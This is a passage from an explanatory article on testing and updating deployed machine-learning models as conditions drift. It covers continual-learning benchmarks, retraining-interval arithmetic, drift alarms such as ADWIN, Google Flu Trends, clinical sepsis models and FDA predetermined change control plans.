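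One of their tasks contains a sudden change. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes data formats. Agents often kept relying on early, incorrect assumptions about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, covers longer professional work. Its 120 tasks each have five levels, and later levels build on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels when it could revise a failed submission once, and completed 23.3% of the tasks. The benchmark did not compare agents with copies whose memory was reset before each task, so these figures do not separate learning from general ability. The agent framework also mattered, as the same six models averaged 28.2% in one and 16.8% in another.

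*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) extends such tests to machine-learning research and measures how an agent's earlier work affects its starting point, choice of experiments and final result.

*FutureSim*, *Continual Learning Bench* and *Continual Learning Exam* all kept the models' weights fixed, so they cannot show whether regular training on the same stream would have corrected the outdated beliefs that remained despite notes and long records.

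## What should change in how deployed models are tested and updated?

A pre-release test measures one model under one set of conditions. Suppose the road authority tests its roadside classifier in March and finds that it labels 95% of images correctly. That figure may no longer apply if the conditions change or the authority updates the classifier. Freezing the classifier rules out updates, but the conditions can still change.

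Medical Device Network (2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and that developers evaluated many of them mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. The FDA noted that such tests provide a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions.

An operator can partly fix this by testing the update policy as well as the model. With five years of labelled images, the road authority could train a model on the first two years and test it on the other three month by month, as in Eval-Stream. During the test, it would apply its planned updates and use each label only after a realistic delay. The result would cover only the kinds of change that occurred in those three years.

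### Four update policies

| Policy | Labels | Cost | Response to change | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | None after release, except for checks | Lowest | None | Accuracy declines unnoticed |
| Retrain on a schedule | A new batch each time | Predictable | Up to one full interval | A sudden change goes uncorrected until the next date |
| Retrain after an alarm | A new batch after each alarm, plus a steady supply if the alarm tracks errors | Varies with the number of alarms | As fast as the alarm | False alarms and missed changes |
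| Adapt continuously | None for test-time adaptation; a steady supply for online learning | Computing and monitoring at every step | Often within a few batches | Errors accumulate, and the model can collapse |

Freezing a deployed model is easiest to justify when a single error is intolerable and a worst-case guarantee covers the conditions of use. Continuous adaptation makes pre-release tests out of date soonest, so systems that use it need a stored copy of the original model and a rule for resetting to it.

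### The best retraining interval

Suppose each retraining restores the roadside classifier to 95% accuracy, after which it loses d = 1 percentage point a month. Each lost point costs the authority k = €200 a month in wasted or missed plough trips. A retraining costs c = €2,500, mostly for labels. If the authority retrains every m months, the loss grows steadily from zero to dm points and averages dm/2. The average monthly cost is therefore

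C(m) = kdm/2 + c/m.

The cost is lowest where its slope, kd/2 − c/m², is zero. This gives

m\* = √(2c/(kd)) = √(5,000/200) = 5 months.

| Interval | Cost of errors per month | Cost of retraining per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | €100 | €2,500 | €2,600 |
| 2.5 months | €250 | €1,000 | €1,250 |
| 5 months | €500 | €500 | €1,000 |
| 10 months | €1,000 | €250 | €1,250 |
| 20 months | €2,000 | €125 | €2,125 |

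The authority doesn't need to know the drift rate precisely. If it guessed a rate four times too high, it would retrain every 2.5 months and pay only 25% more than necessary.

Late labels raise the cost without changing the best retraining interval. If the newest labels are always two months old, a retrained classifier starts two points behind, which adds €400 a month whatever the schedule. The authority could avoid this cost by getting labels sooner, but not by retraining more often.

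Scheduled retraining works poorly when changes are sudden. If a new lens lowers accuracy by 15 points at a random moment, the next scheduled retraining is 2.5 months away on average, and the errors cost €7,500 before then. An alarm that led to retraining within half a month would limit the cost of errors to €1,500, but the extra retraining would cost €2,500.

The formula also assumes that retraining improves the model. Retraining on newer data made the hospital readmission model in *Wild-Time* worse, so each retrained model needs its own test before release.

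### How drift alarms work

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", is a widely used alarm that tracks a single number, such as a classifier's error rate. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users would not have to guess how fast their data change. It works as follows:

1. Add each new result to a window, as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label.
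2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, and compare their error rates. Repeat this for other split points.
3. If any two parts differ by more than a threshold ε, drop the oldest results and check again. A drop caused by a rising error rate is the alarm.

The threshold is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2h ), with h = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁),

where n is the total number of results and δ limits the probability of a false alarm. Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on the rates of both false alarms and missed changes.

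Suppose the older part has 1,000 results with 5% errors, and a new lens raises the error rate to 20%. With δ = 0.05, and ignoring chance variation, the alarm goes off after about 350 new labels. That takes less than 18 hours if every image gets a label, but more than two weeks if plough drivers report on 20 images a day. Smaller changes take far longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 3,900 new labels, even with 10,000 older results for comparison.

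A test on unlabelled inputs can respond sooner. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, could compare the brightness of 500 images from the period of the original test with that of the latest 500. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two samples in the share of images below any given brightness:

D = max_b | F_old(b) − F_new(b) |.

If nothing has changed and the images are independent, D exceeds 0.086 about 5% of the time. If 20% of the old images and 35% of the new ones have a brightness below 60, D is at least 0.15 and the alarm goes off. The camera takes 500 images in 25 hours, and nobody has to label them.

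In practice the false alarm rate would be above 5%, because images taken minutes apart resemble one another. Testing more features also produces more false alarms. Even with independent images, an operator would expect about one false alarm a day from 20 such daily tests.

### When inputs change but accuracy does not

An input alarm can correctly detect a change in the inputs and still be a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose the classifier is 95% accurate by day and 94% accurate at night. If the share of night images rises from 30% to 60% as winter approaches, any test of brightness will raise an alarm. But overall accuracy falls only from 94.7% to 94.4%, so retraining would waste money.

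The opposite error, in which accuracy falls but an input test raises no alarm, is worse. It can happen if the authority redefines "snowy" while the images stay the same.

An input alarm is therefore a better reason to collect labels than to retrain. A random sample of 400 labelled images is enough to estimate an accuracy near 95% to within about two points. The authority would need to sample regularly, not just after alarms, to notice a change in what the labels mean.

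### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008. It used the volume of certain searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) came out one to two weeks later. In Google's early validation across nine regions, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC figures that the model had not trained on.

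According to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), *Nature* reported in February 2013 that Flu Trends was estimating more than double the CDC's figure. The original measure of success, correlation, could have missed this kind of error, because estimates that are always exactly twice the truth correlate perfectly with it.

Flu Trends had labels to learn from, because the CDC kept publishing its figures. Lazer and colleagues found that even three-week-old CDC data were a better guide to current flu levels than Flu Trends was. Combining the two sources and regularly recalibrating Flu Trends worked substantially better than using either source alone. The simplest recalibration would halve this week's estimate if recent estimates had been twice the CDC's figures. They conclude that Flu Trends could have largely corrected itself by using this information.

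### Clinical models from 2008 to 2019

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) measured drift in the records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They divided the patients into four three-year periods and trained networks to predict death, a long stay, sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and the need for a ventilator. Performance deteriorated most for sepsis, where a network trained on patients from 2008–2010 had an AUC up to 0.090 lower on later patients than a network trained on the later period itself.

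The table shows what this would mean for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors act on any predicted risk above 10%.

| Training data | Test data | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 25 | 4 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 32 | 5 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 29 | 3 |
| 2008–2016, aligned with unlabelled 2017–2019 data | 2017–2019 | 28 | 3 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 |

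Doctors who relied on the original test would have expected the results in the first row but got those in the second. Retraining on data up to 2016 prevented two of the five missed cases and three of the 32 false alarms. Aligning the features with those of 1,500 unlabelled recent patients made almost no further difference. The last row is a best case, because it requires labelled data from the same period as the test.

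Guo and colleagues also treated the past periods as domains and tried IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL and two other methods from the one-shot literature. Some did slightly better than ERM and others slightly worse. Tuning tended to produce settings so weak that the methods barely affected training, and stronger settings did not help.

Their results also show the limits of input alarms. The models for death and for long stays covered the same patients, but the one for long stays was affected more by drift. A test that looked only at the patients' records would have given the same result for both. The study can't show how often a hospital should retrain, because the anonymised records gave dates only to within three years.

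Later clinical evidence is somewhat more encouraging. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023) supports pretraining networks on many unlabelled health records. It also describes a widely used sepsis model from Epic, developed on data from 2013–2015, that performed worse than expected and produced many false alerts at Michigan Medicine in 2018–2019. Both the hospital and the years had changed, so that case doesn't isolate the effect of time. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* (2026) cites a study in which domain generalisation methods helped predict readmission among diabetic patients. But that study tested transfer between hospitals and patient groups, which is closer to the one-shot setting.

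### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised medical device in the United States generally has to apply to the FDA again, which makes frequent retraining impractical. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency proposed predetermined change control plans as an alternative in 2019, and Congress authorised them in 2022. Under such a plan, the FDA reviews planned changes together with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new application.

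The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** each planned change, its expected frequency, and whether software or people will carry it out.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together.

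The protocol should state what triggers retraining, such as a set quantity of new data or an observed drift. It should also explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, which amounts to choosing a training window. The manufacturer must set the acceptance criteria in advance and keep the test data separate from the training data. If an update fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the cause, it must record the failure and withhold the update.

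The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If each update is allowed to be one point less accurate than the last, 12 monthly updates could lose 12 points and still pass every test against the previous version.

A plan can include automatic updates, though the FDA suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them. The plan cannot change the device's intended use. A significant change outside the plan is likely to require a new application. The FDA can take legal action against a manufacturer that departs from its plan.

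Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease, has already gone through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes the conditions. The new version had to meet the original sensitivity and specificity targets on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. It also had to perform no worse than the old version, within a set margin, in patient subgroups.

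The current version of the guidance is the FDA's final *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also covers labelling and the changes that still require a new application. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

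Other regulators are taking a similar approach. The EU's AI Act exempts changes defined in advance from a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. The MHRA, the British regulator, supports plans that define changes in advance, according to its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, although UK device law does not yet provide for them.

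Few American manufacturers use the plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Public documents for 72% of those plans included all four elements the researchers looked for. The researchers called the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and could not identify the barriers. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), in a different sample from 2024.

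A more basic criticism is that the plans handle changes to the model much better than changes in the world. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* observes that US quality rules require new checks after release when a manufacturer changes a device's design, but generative AI's performance may drift without any distinct change. A frozen classifier's performance may also drift when its patients change. Under the guidance, manufacturers should monitor performance as they make planned changes, but most AI devices have no plan.

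In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. According to FDA Law Blog, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Its suggestions include periodic benchmark tests, alerts for declining performance, and having clinicians review samples of a device's output.
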